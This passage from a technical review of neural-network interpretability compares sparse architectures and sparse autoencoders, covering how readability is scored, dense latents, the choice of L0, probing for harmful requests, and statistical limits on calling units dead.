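Bai and Ma compared CRATE with GPT-2 models of the same depth and width, trained on the same text. They scored each neuron by having one language model describe when the neuron fires and another use that description to predict its activations on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, multiplied by 100. They used three versions of the test. The first mixes the excerpts that activate the neuron most with random ones, the second uses only random excerpts, and the third, which they adapted from Bricken and colleagues, uses much shorter excerpts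 that cover the full range of activations.

| Layers | Top and random: CRATE | GPT-2 | Random only: CRATE | GPT-2 | Short excerpts: CRATE | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 | 4.2 | 6.95 | 1.95 | 11.35 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.57 | 8.43 | 1.37 | 11.23 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 | 5.4 | 6.36 | 3.14 | 10.4 | 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 6.34 | 5.12 | 2.67 | 8.88 | 8.65 |

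CRATE scored higher than the other model at every depth except with a single layer, where it did clearly worse. The headline gain of 103% is the random-only result at six layers, where CRATE scored 6.36 and the other model scored 3.14. Both scores are very low on a scale where 100 is a perfect prediction. At twelve layers, the two models scored almost the same on two of the three tests.

Some of the gap also seems to come from the weak model that predicted the activations. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the two-layer CRATE averaged 7.75 on the top-and-random test and the two-layer GPT-2 averaged 4.35. When Bai and Ma repeated the test with the 70-billion-parameter version, the averages were 7.25 and 7.1. The gap at three layers shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6, but the gap at six layers barely changed. Bai and Ma conclude that the choice of model doesn't affect their findings,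 which seems too strong a claim for the shallow models.

They did rule out two simpler explanations for CRATE's more interpretable neurons. The first was that CRATE predicts text less well than GPT-2, but a half-trained CRATE, which predicts even worse, had less interpretable neurons than the finished one. The second was that CRATE has fewer parameters, but the twelve-layer CRATE scored higher on all three tests than a six-layer GPT-2 of almost exactly the same size.

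A more serious problem is that the CRATE activations Bai and Ma scored were denser than those of GPT-2. They explain that the activations come from different places, since CRATE's code is its full representation while GPT-2 adds its feedforward output to a dense vector. That may be a good reason to prefer CRATE's design, but having fewer active neurons cannot explain why CRATE's neurons were easier to describe.

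### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They took an ordinary transformer with five layers and a hidden size of 256 and added a TopK rule to each feedforward block,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big),$$

so that at most $K$ neurons can be active on a token. They trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, with seven widths and five settings of $K$, one of which had no limit. The model they studied most has 8,192 neurons per layer, 32 times the hidden size, and $K = 8$. The average neuron in it fires on about 0.1% of tokens.

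Their automated interpretability score works differently from Bai and Ma's. GPT-4o-mini reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a description. It then uses only the description to sort 20 new passages into ten on which the neuron fires and ten on which it doesn't. The score is the share of passages it sorts correctly, averaged over 100 randomly chosen neurons. Guessing gives 0.5.

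| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, $K = 8$ | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model scores 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss, but it is also eight times wider. Comparing it with the dense model of equal width isolates the effect of sparsity better, and there the gain is 30%. Both differences are large, and the intervals are far apart. The sparse model scores 0.366 above chance, compared with 0.105 for the dense model with the same loss and 0.167 for the one of equal width.

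Korznikov and colleagues also looked at 20 random neurons themselves and found that each responded to a specific concept, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. This is encouraging, but even if 14% of the neurons were unreadable, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in 20.

The neurons are also useful for tracing computations. Given a story in which hungry Jack "went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. The team searched for a small set of neurons that would preserve this prediction with all others set to zero, and found that eleven were enough to keep 95% of the probability. Some of these fire on individual words in the prompt, some fire on a character's hunger, and some promote verbs. Removing only those eleven cut the probability to a fifth. In 14 of 15 further prompts, the team reached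 the same 95% with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

In another experiment they compressed one sparse layer by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the input-output behaviour of its 8,192 neurons. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", the words that follow "together", and expressions of time. They trained the dense layer with squared error, so this loss doesn't prevent polysemanticity when a dense layer has too few neurons.

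Sparsity made the model's predictions somewhat worse, but width compensated. Across the 35 models, the loss followed approximately

$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by the hidden size. By this formula, reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 without increasing the loss takes about 2.3 times as many neurons.

When more neurons are added, many of them stop firing. The team counted a neuron as dead if it fired on less than one in a million cases in the validation set, which is slightly looser than never firing. In the model they chose, 3.5% of the neurons were dead, or about 1,400 of 40,960. At twice the width and the same $K$, the figure was 22.9%, and with $K = 16$ it was 15.7%. These neurons were dead even though the team checked for inactive neurons every 1,000 training steps and reinitialised them.

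They picked their main model partly because it was the sparsest one with an acceptable share of dead neurons. Dead neurons therefore limit how sparse this method can make a model, and they may do the same in language models trained with an L1 penalty, where many neurons can also go inactive. Dead neurons have less effect on the interpretability score. The test requires passages on which a neuron fires, so it leaves out dead neurons, but these are only 3.5% of the total, too few to explain a gap of this size.

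The evidence still comes from one small model family. All 35 models share a random seed, and the interpretability comparison includes only one sparse setting, so it doesn't show how readability changes as $K$ falls. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a model this small, trained on children's stories, learns mostly surface patterns and simple narrative conventions. It doesn't learn abstract reasoning or world knowledge, where neurons might be hardest to describe.

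### How a high score and polysemantic neurons fit together

The Sparse Transformer result is compatible with the one-hot experiments, though it seems to refute them. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a language model's architecture can't make it *fully* monosemantic. An average score of 0.866 doesn't contradict that, and neurons could reach that average in quite different ways.

An average score of 0.865 is possible whether most neurons are monosemantic or none are. If GPT-4o-mini describes 73% of the neurons perfectly and its descriptions of the other 27% are useless, the average is $0.73 \times 1 + 0.27 \times 0.5 = 0.865$. The average is the same if every neuron has a main meaning, which accounts for 73% of the active passages in the test, and an unrelated second meaning that the description leaves out. In that case, the model gets all ten silent passages right and, on average,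 7.3 of the ten active ones.

The test can easily miss the second case. The description comes from the passages with the strongest activations, and the test samples active passages in proportion to activation strength, so a second meaning that produces only weak activations will rarely appear in either set.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a neuron is monosemantic, because the score measures whether a short text can predict when the neuron fires. That is valuable in itself, but a neuron with two clear meanings can also score well. In the toy model with four features, the description "fires on A or B" predicts the polysemantic neuron's behaviour without error. A language model can write such a description whenever both meanings appear among the top passages.

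There are also reasons to expect the Sparse Transformer's neurons to be more monosemantic than those of a one-hot model. Choosing one neuron out of 8,192 conveys 13 bits, while choosing a set of eight conveys about 89. A layer with eight active neurons can represent several features of a token separately, so there is less need to pack them into one neuron. Children's stories also contain fewer features than general text, and 8,192 neurons may be nearly enough for them. If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink as the text becomes more varied, unless the layers also become wider. Nobody seems to have tested this. One could test it directly by training models with $K = 1$ and $K = 8$ on the same data at several widths and counting the meanings of each neuron.

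### Sparse weights and sparse experts

Two other kinds of sparsity are easy to mistake for sparse activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), researchers at OpenAI made most of a model's weights zero. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every token, and a model can have sparse weights without sparse activations, or the reverse. A neuron connected to only two of its 256 inputs can fire on every token if its bias is large enough, and one connected to all 256 can fire once in a million tokens if its bias is very negative.

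According to Korznikov and colleagues, sparse weights yield compact circuits that people can inspect. This makes sense, since a neuron with few connections has few inputs that could activate it. The finding is evidence that cutting connections makes a computation easier to trace, but it is little evidence about whether rarely active neurons are easier to describe.

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in another way, sending each token through only a few of their many feedforward blocks. Their designers wanted to save computation, and Korznikov and colleagues note that the units in the active blocks remain polysemantic.

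### Sparseness and human judgement in vision models

All the scores for language models so far come from other language models, but for vision models there is a large set of human measurements. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image classifiers. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images activates it more. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5. When the examples were real photographs, the models averaged about 0.8.

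Some units were much easier for people to understand than others, even within one model, so the team looked for properties that could predict the difference. One hypothesis was that units which fire sparsely respond to a particular image feature and are therefore easier to understand. The team tested it with two measures of sparsity. The first was the share of positions in a unit's activation map that are zero after ReLU, averaged over the ImageNet validation images. The second was the share of images on which the whole map is zero, which is 1 minus the unit's activation density over images. Neither measure had a meaningful relationship with the interpretability score.

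This is the most direct human evidence on the question, and it counts against the idea that rare firing by itself makes a unit readable. But nobody trained these networks to be sparse, so the result covers only the differences in sparseness that arise in ordinary training. Noise in the measurements could also hide a modest correlation, because only about 30 people judged each unit, which gives a unit with a true score of 0.8 a standard error of about 0.07. The main test used only images from the two extremes of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images for two of the models, performance dropped sharply, so people understood much less of the units' overall behaviour than the score of 0.8 suggests.

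Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, report a positive link between interpretability and a different kind of sparsity. They find support for the idea that interpretable features are "more sparsely localized on the data manifold". The data manifold is the set of natural images, arranged so that similar images lie close together. A feature is localized if the images that activate it come from a small region of the manifold.

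Zimmermann and colleagues' two measures don't capture whether a unit is localized. Either measure could give the same value to a localized unit that fires only on keyboards and to a non-localized unit that fires equally rarely on a mixture of keyboards, faces and trees.

However, the positive result is partly built into the method. Klindt and colleagues measure a unit's interpretability by how similar its five most activating images are to one another, with similarity computed by a neural network. Images from a small region of the manifold are similar almost by definition, so localized units would score well even if people found them no easier to understand. They did find reasonable agreement between a related test and the human data for early layers of one network.

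## Whether sparse autoencoders yield readable features

A sparse autoencoder learns a sparse code for the activations of an already trained network, leaving the network unchanged. Studies in 2023 found its latents much easier to describe than neurons. Later work has raised doubts about latents that fire often, about the right L0, and about whether the latents active on a token together describe it.

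### The first scores

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

One of these latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic script is very rare in the training data, but it makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. The share rises from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at the strongest. The neuron whose activity correlates best with this latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who studied only neurons would probably have missed the Arabic feature. A second transformer, trained from a different random seed, gave a latent whose activations had a 0.91 correlation with those of the Arabic latent.

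The team chose this example because Arabic script is easy to identify automatically. To assess typical latents, one team member scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The 14-point rubric covered the annotator's confidence in an explanation, how well the unit's activations and its effects on the output matched it, and how specific the explanation was. To catch second meanings that appear only at weak activations, the annotator drew examples from eleven equal intervals of each unit's activation range and scored each interval separately.

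The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, which means the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median interval from a latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

One annotator from the team itself is weak evidence, but two automated tests gave similar results. In the first, the language model Claude described each unit and then predicted its activations on new text, much more accurately for latents than for neurons. In the second, Claude used the description to judge which tokens the unit makes the model more likely to output, from a list that was half strongly promoted tokens and half random ones. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The second test is more independent because the autoencoder trains only on the activations, without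 information about how the model uses them.

A dictionary could be readable and still miss most of what the layer does. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the model's loss rose, compared with setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}}.$$

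The reconstruction recovered 79% of the loss, meaning that if removing the layer's activations raised the loss by 1, replacing them with the reconstruction would raise it by 0.21. A dictionary of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. These figures don't measure how much of the layer people understand, because the reconstructions use every latent in the dictionary, readable or not.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tested small models with several layers. They mainly decomposed the residual stream, the vector that passes through the model, with each layer adding its output to it. For comparison, they scored the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis.

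In early layers, the latents had far higher automated interpretability scores than the alternatives. By layer 4 independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the latents had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the test may partly explain this decline, because late latents are often best explained by their effect on the output, which the model writing the descriptions didn't see. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

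Their next experiment gives better evidence that sparsity itself matters. They gave a model sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, where the correct next word is "Bob". They then replaced the values of some latents with values from the same sentences with Vanessa in place of Bob, and measured how closely the output matched the model's output for the Vanessa sentences. An equally close match required replacing fewer latents than principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

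### The control with shuffled weights

A readable latent might reflect structure in the text rather than anything the model has learned to compute. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each of the trained model's weight matrices, which keeps the same weights but destroys their arrangement. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as code, and the team couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. The team concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

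This seems right, but the control also exposes a weakness of automated scores. A latent that fires only on the token "span" is easy to describe, and the description would predict its activations almost perfectly, so the latent would score highly even though it comes from a shuffled model. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has captured what a model learned, unless a shuffled model scores much lower on the same test. Interventions are more informative. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent from the trained model's activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters.

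### Scoring latents without descriptions

An automated score depends on both the latent and the language model that describes it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removes the description. A judge must pick out the intruder from five short excerpts, four that activate a latent and one that doesn't. The four come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones.

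The two researchers judged 56 latents themselves, from TopK autoencoders ($k = 32$) on a model with 135 million parameters. The researchers' accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 20% for guessing, and reached 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents tended to be lower than the human scores and had a rank correlation of 0.85 with them. This makes it less likely that latents score well with language models because of patterns people can't see.

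In a second version, all five excerpts activate the latent, but one does so at a different strength from the others. If a latent only indicated whether a single feature was present, excerpts with strong and weak activations would look alike and accuracy would be about 20%. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when the intruder came from the weakest tenth of activations and the others came from the strongest tenth. Many latents therefore do not mean quite the same thing at every strength. Bricken and colleagues had also found that their interpretations of latents fitted weaker activations less well. They suggested that a latent's direction might differ slightly from the feature's.

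### Averages that hide the busiest latents

The usual average score gives the same weight to a latent that fires on a third of all tokens and one that fires on one in a million. (Dead latents get no weight at all.) In a 2025 post from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent's score $s_i$ by its activation density $f_i$:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i}.$$

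The denominator on the right is the average L0. The weighted score is the average score of the latents found by picking nonzero activations at random, so it is closer to what a reader of the code encounters.

The two averages can differ greatly. Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 latents that each fire on 0.01% of tokens and score 0.9, and 100 latents that each fire on 40% of tokens and score 0.1. The uniform average is about 0.9, but the weighted average is 0.13 because 40 of the 41.6 latents active on an average token are low-scoring. Smith and colleagues describe a similar extreme case, in which most latents stand for particular pairs of words while a small group does all the real reconstruction.

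They compared several kinds of autoencoder, each with about 131,000 latents, on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The uniform averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly all the autoencoders. At every level of sparsity, latents that fired more often had lower scores. Both results support the original argument for sparse codes.

Penalising L0 does little to prevent latents from firing this often, because L0 depends only on the sum of the densities. One latent that fires on 20% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as ten that each fire on 2%. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's density, so the single latent contributes 0.04 and the ten rarer ones contribute 0.004 in total. The new term removed most latents that fired on more than about 10% of tokens and made reconstruction slightly worse. Weighted scores tended to be higher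 than those of standard JumpReLU autoencoders. At high L0, the scores rose with L0, which the team could not explain. They also acknowledged that the penalty may simply split one unreadable latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to read.

Anthropic had run into the same problem a year earlier. To keep the penalty from shrinking activations as L1 does, the team tried one that levels off, $\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bz)$. With $A = B = 1$, its slope is 1 near zero, like that of the L1 penalty, but only about 0.01 at $z = 3$, so it barely shrinks strong activations. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the new autoencoders did better on the usual measures, recovering more of the model's loss at the same L0, often by a wide margin. However, their latents were much harder to interpret.

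Anthropic's team traced the poor readability to more latents with high densities, some above 10%. Varying the tanh penalty's two parameters and the architecture didn't solve the problem. Even a strong tanh penalty didn't remove the frequent latents, which is evidence against the simplest version of the obvious explanation, that the L1 penalty keeps latents rare by continuing to penalise strong activations. Anthropic presented these results as preliminary, but they are a clear counterexample to the assumption that a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy gives more readable latents.

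### Latents that fire on a tenth of tokens or more

Both teams treated frequent latents as a defect. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of these latents reflect something the model represents. They call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and note that in many autoencoders a substantial share of latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens.

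To test whether autoencoder training alone creates dense latents, researchers identified the directions of the dense latents in an autoencoder trained on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed everything along these directions from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser latents, dense latents still appeared. Dense latents must therefore arise at least partly from the model's activations.

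Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. This makes sense if the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative. A latent can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs one latent for each sign, and if the quantity is rarely near zero, one of the two is almost always active.

Sun and colleagues found meanings for several groups of dense latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which is always relevant to predicting what comes next. Others, near the output, promote or suppress tokens that begin with a certain letter. One for R fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Others affect how evenly the model spreads its prediction over possible tokens. The text on which these fire reveals little about them, so a test based on that text would probably rate them unreadable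 even though their function can be identified.

Another group of latents seems to have no fixed meaning. One pair switched between facts about casinos and the search for a buyer in one text, and between health care and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues artificially activated such latents while the model was writing and had a language model compare the result with passages on which the latents fire. For the pairs that responded best, the judging model found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. If these latents track whatever topic is current, no single description will work for all texts.

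The paper's title overstates the evidence. Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The removal experiment shows that the activations contain something dense, but not that it is readable. It is still a good reason not to use a penalty to eliminate these latents, because an autoencoder without them might look more readable while omitting or obscuring something the model uses. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post raised a similar objection to the squared penalty, and one of the researchers replied that the problem was "pretty plausible".

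### How a wrong L0 mixes features

Most papers treat L0 as a free choice between more accurate reconstruction and a sparser code. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value and that setting it to a different one gives incorrect latents.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that features A and B have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 when present, and that L0 is so low that the latent for A never fires. The autoencoder can still reduce its error by using B to predict A. Under squared error, the best prediction is A's average strength given whether B is present.

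| A is present on | Best amount of A in the decoder's bias | Best amount of A in B's latent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of inputs with B, 30% of the others | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 40% of inputs with B, 40% of the others | 0.4 | 0 |
| 20% of inputs with B, 50% of the others | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Unless features A and B are independent, the latent for B points partly toward or away from A. The decoder is then more accurate on average, but the latent no longer represents B alone.

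Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern in small artificial datasets whose true features they knew. In one, each of five features was present 40% of the time, so the correct L0 was 2. The first feature was correlated with the other four, which were not correlated with each other. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They started another from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature, with the same sign as the correlation, but nothing from each other.

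Most topics in language rarely occur together, so negative mixing could be widespread. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that has a negative Harry Potter component.

A larger dataset had 50 features and a correct L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, the trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while one built from the correct features had 4.88. Anyone comparing autoencoders by their reconstruction at a given sparsity would therefore have rejected the correct one. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also produced mixed latents but left many correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent.

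Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs that latents mix features. Most features are absent from any given input, so most unmixed latents should be nearly perpendicular to its activation vector. Mixed latents overlap with many more vectors. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, this overlap rose steeply when L0 fell much below 200. Accuracy on more than 100 classification tasks, using only a few latents for each, also peaked at an L0 of around 200. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

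The mechanism is convincing, but the L0 of 200 is less certain. The artificial features were perpendicular, and a language model may not have a definite number of features present at a time. There may also be no single L0 that suits a whole dictionary. At 750, some latents in one autoencoder seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

The advice to raise L0 also seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that weighted scores usually fall as L0 rises. Both could be right, since a latent that is mostly B with a little of A may still fire mainly on B and be easy to describe, but the A mixed into it could make it a worse classifier. If so, the most readable code and the most accurate one have different L0 values.

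### Whether the active latents describe the input

Listing an input's active latents explains it only if the set as a whole behaves like a list of properties. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this by adding adjectives to nouns.

Their inputs were sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on the word "shovel" in the first sentence should remain active in the second, perhaps with a few more for its colour. The team built 200 such sequences with up to five adjectives each and measured the share of the noun's original latents that stopped firing:

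$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|},$$

where $S_0$ is the set of latents active on the noun alone and $S_k$ is the set after $k$ adjectives. The share was typically between 20% and 60%. If 50 latents were active on "shovel", for example, between 10 and 30 of them would fall silent. Losses grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the model. The pattern was broadly the same in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

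The model may still represent the shovel after these latents disappear. In the middle layers of the main model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Most of these had pre-activations close to zero when they disappeared, so they had weakened until they no longer counted as active rather than being strongly suppressed. The lost latents had slightly lower automated scores than those that stayed.

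In larger dictionaries, specific latents often take over from general ones, so a latent for yellow tools might replace the one for tools. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because autoencoders designed to prevent it showed similar losses. They also think interference between overlapping directions is not enough to explain the size of the effect.

Some of the loss may be legitimate, because many latents respond to a token in a particular context. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents in one dictionary that respond mainly to the word "the" in different settings. A latent that fires on nouns directly after "a" should stop firing when "yellow" comes between them. It is unclear how much of a 20% to 60% loss such latents could explain. Even if they explained all of it, the set of active latents would not be a list of the object's properties.

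Bolik and colleagues also compared the sets with human judgement. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on either. Grouping words by this measure recovered human categories, such as birds, no better than grouping them by the model's ordinary activation vectors. Within a category, the similarities barely correlated with people's judgements of what is typical, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

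This second result is less damaging to autoencoders because earlier work had found that the model's own vectors also do poorly at typicality. A faithful description of a model should reproduce the similarities the model uses, even when they differ from human judgments, and the latent sets tracked the model's similarities more closely than human ones.

When Bolik and colleagues grouped snippets of ordinary text by their shared latents, the groups were often coherent. One consisted of reports about summits and conferences, often matched on the name of the host city or organisation. In artificial data with independent features, wide enough autoencoders correctly kept the old latents when a new feature appeared. Autoencoders failed to do this with real language, where an adjective can change how the model represents the noun after it.

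### Finding a concept that people already have

Smith and colleagues tried a more practical task, detecting whether a user's request to a chat model is harmful. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the coordinates of an activation vector, with weights learned from labelled examples. They compared this probe with ones that use only a few latents, which they expected to work better on unfamiliar data because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

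The team trained the probes on about 4,000 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources with different jailbreaks. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new requests, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful request above every harmless one. A probe using the best single latent could not fit even the training data well. With about 20 latents, the probe worked on familiar data but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

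Part of the problem is that the autoencoder discards information. A linear probe trained on its reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations. Further training on chat data reduced this gap only to 0.039. According to Smith and colleagues, a parallel project by Kantamneni and colleagues tested many more datasets and found that probes based on latents rarely performed best, and did so mainly when the labels were very unreliable or possibly when there was little data. The Google DeepMind team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not consider the method useless.

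One commenter objected that the test starts from a human concept and then looks for it in the model. The model might use a slightly different concept of harm, and an autoencoder that correctly found the model's concept would still do worse than a probe trained on the human labels. Smith and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses. On this view, poor probing results are weak evidence about whether the latents are readable, but they do show that the latents are less useful for finding things people already know how to label.

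Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the many people who had hoped for a complete and highly accurate account of a model's computation had reason to be disappointed. He had expected less and saw value in even a vague understanding. He and his colleagues had earlier used latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender without any data labelled by gender, which a linear probe for gender would have needed.

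The latents also helped Smith and colleagues check the data in their own experiment. One latent that separated harmful requests from harmless ones very well seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, and the team corrected this before training the final probes. The correction probably helped the linear probe too, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an autoencoder, by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe.

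## How to tell a dead unit from a rare one

Readability scores leave out units that never fire. A silent unit may be dead, or it may respond to something so rare that it did not occur in the data. On a million tokens of English, a unit that fires only on Cherokee text looks the same as a unit that can't fire at all.

### What silence shows

Suppose that a unit has an activation density of $p$ and that a sample contains $N$ independent tokens. The unit is silent on one token with probability $1-p$, and on all of them with probability

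$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

The probability that a unit with density $p$ stays silent for $N$ tokens is about $e^{-pN}$, which falls below 5% once $pN$ exceeds about 3. If a unit has been silent for $N$ tokens, we can therefore be 95% confident that its density is below $3/N$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the same rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death. If none of 300 patients died, the risk of death could still be as high as 1%.

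The rule gives only an upper limit. A larger sample lowers the limit, but no sample can bring it to zero.

Researchers have looked for dead units in samples of very different sizes. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) counts the neurons that are silent throughout a batch of 8,192 tokens. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) uses over 20 million tokens to look for dead neurons in OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has been silent for 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues checked for latents that had been silent for 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, or about 102 million vectors.

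| | Tokens | Upper limit on density (95%) | Chance that a unit of density 0.00001 is silent | Chance that a unit of density 0.0000001 is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild and Anderson | 8,192 | 0.0004 | 92% | 99.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million | 0.0000003 | practically 0 | 37% |
| Voita and colleagues | 20 million | 0.00000015 | practically 0 | 14% |
| Bricken and colleagues | 102 million | 0.00000003 | practically 0 | 0.004% |

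Bricken and colleagues found readable latents at a density of 0.00001, yet a unit with this density would be silent throughout a sample of 8,192 tokens, and so look dead, 92% of the time. A sample of 300,000 independent tokens would include at least one activation 95% of the time. Wild and Anderson's figures show how much sample size matters. In the fifth of their model's six layers, about 49% of neurons were silent on an average sequence of 512 tokens, but only 14% were silent on all 16 sequences in the batch.

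The 95% applies to each unit separately, so a layer with many units can contain many exceptions. If all 32,768 neurons in one of Wild and Anderson's layers had a density of exactly $3/N$, about 1,600 of them would be silent even though none was dead. The number of units that fired exactly once is a rough guide to how common such cases are. A unit expected to fire once in the sample has a 37% chance of firing exactly once and the same chance of staying silent. If thousands of units are silent and hardly any fired just once, most of the silent ones are either dead or much rarer than one in $N$.

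Some researchers call a unit dead even if it fires occasionally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an activation rate below 0.01% as an example, but notes that the threshold should depend on the setting. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) typically uses the same value. This cut-off is easier to measure than complete silence, but it would classify readable latents that fire only 0.001% of the time as dead. One of Bricken and colleagues' latents responds mainly to abbreviations of the journal name PLOS One and fires on about 0.02% of tokens. A similar latent for a journal cited a tenth as often would count as dead. Percentages of dead units are therefore not comparable between papers that use different cut-offs.

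### Clustered tokens and missing text

The $3/N$ rule assumes independent tokens, but neighbouring tokens usually come from the same document and share its language and topic. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data. If those tokens were scattered at random, a unit that responds to Arabic would be silent in only about one in 40,000 samples of 8,192 tokens. But if 0.13% of sequences were entirely in Arabic and the others contained none, a batch of 16 sequences would contain no Arabic 98% of the time.

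What matters is the number of separate occasions on which a unit could have fired. If a unit fires $m$ times on average in each sequence where it fires at all, the chance of silence is about $e^{-pN/m}$, and the upper limit on its density rises from $3/N$ to

$$p < \frac{3m}{N}.$$

If a unit fires 100 times in each relevant sequence, seeing no activations in 20 million tokens puts an upper limit of 0.000015 on its density, instead of 0.00000015. A unit with a density of 0.00001 would have about a 14% chance of never firing in the sample.

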